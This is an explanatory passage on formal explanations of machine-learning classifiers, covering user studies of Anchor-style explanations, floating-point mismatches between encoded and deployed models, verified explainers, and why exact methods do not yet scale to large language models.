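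The psychologist Ruth Byrne argues that people affected by a decision often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome, which favours contrastive explanations. In a user study published in 2018 by the developers of Anchor, participants predicted a model's behaviour on new instances more accurately with anchors than with linear explanations or no explanation. Sufficient reasons have the same if-then form as anchors, so they may share this advantage. But they are often longer, and the study did not test whether a formal guarantee helps people make better decisions.

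### The encoded model and the deployed model

The solver works on an encoding of the model, so the guarantee covers the deployed program only if the program and the encoding make the same decisions. The two can differ in how they prepare the inputs, for example if the program divides ages into different intervals than the encoding does. Their arithmetic can also differ. Ignatiev and colleagues encode boosted trees with exact fractions, but programs that run such models normally use floating-point numbers, which store only a limited number of digits.

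Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. With standard double-precision numbers, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If a classifier says "yes" only to totals above 0.6, the two orders lead to different decisions.

Such errors matter only when a score is very close to a threshold or two classes are almost tied, but a solver searches the entire feature space, including the points where this happens. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs for which a neural network violated robustness claims that a verifier had supposedly proved, because the verifier did not model floating-point arithmetic correctly. An explanation that relies on such a verifier could be wrong for the same reason.

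The explainer may also contain programming errors. In 2023, Aurélie Hurault and Joao Marques-Silva proved explanation algorithms for monotone classifiers correct in Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and generated an explainer from the verified proofs. Many SAT solvers can also output a proof that a formula has no solution, which a simpler program can check. Both methods reduce the amount of software that users have to trust. Neither proves that the encoding matches the classifier in use, so developers have to verify that separately or derive the encoding from the arithmetic the deployed classifier uses.

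### Large models

Formal explanations are still far from covering the largest AI models. Language models are many orders of magnitude larger than ResNet-2B, an image classifier already too large for exact methods alone. There is also no obvious way to restrict language models' inputs to small changes. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^5000 different inputs of 1,000 fragments each.

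A language model's outputs also have to be grouped into something like classes. For numerical predictions, Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount. A similar rule for text would have to determine when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. If a second model made that judgement, the guarantee would cover only the two models combined, and would depend on the second model's judgements being correct.

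Applying the logical definitions to a sample of the model's recorded behaviour avoids the need to encode the model. Létoffé and colleagues describe this as a rigorous alternative to tools such as Anchor. A set of values counts as sufficient if no instance in the sample has the same values and a different output. This works for a model of any size, but the guarantee covers only the sample. If a sample of university applicants contained no rejected applicants with a good GPA, G alone would count as a sufficient reason for admission, even though the classifier rejects applicants who have only a good GPA.
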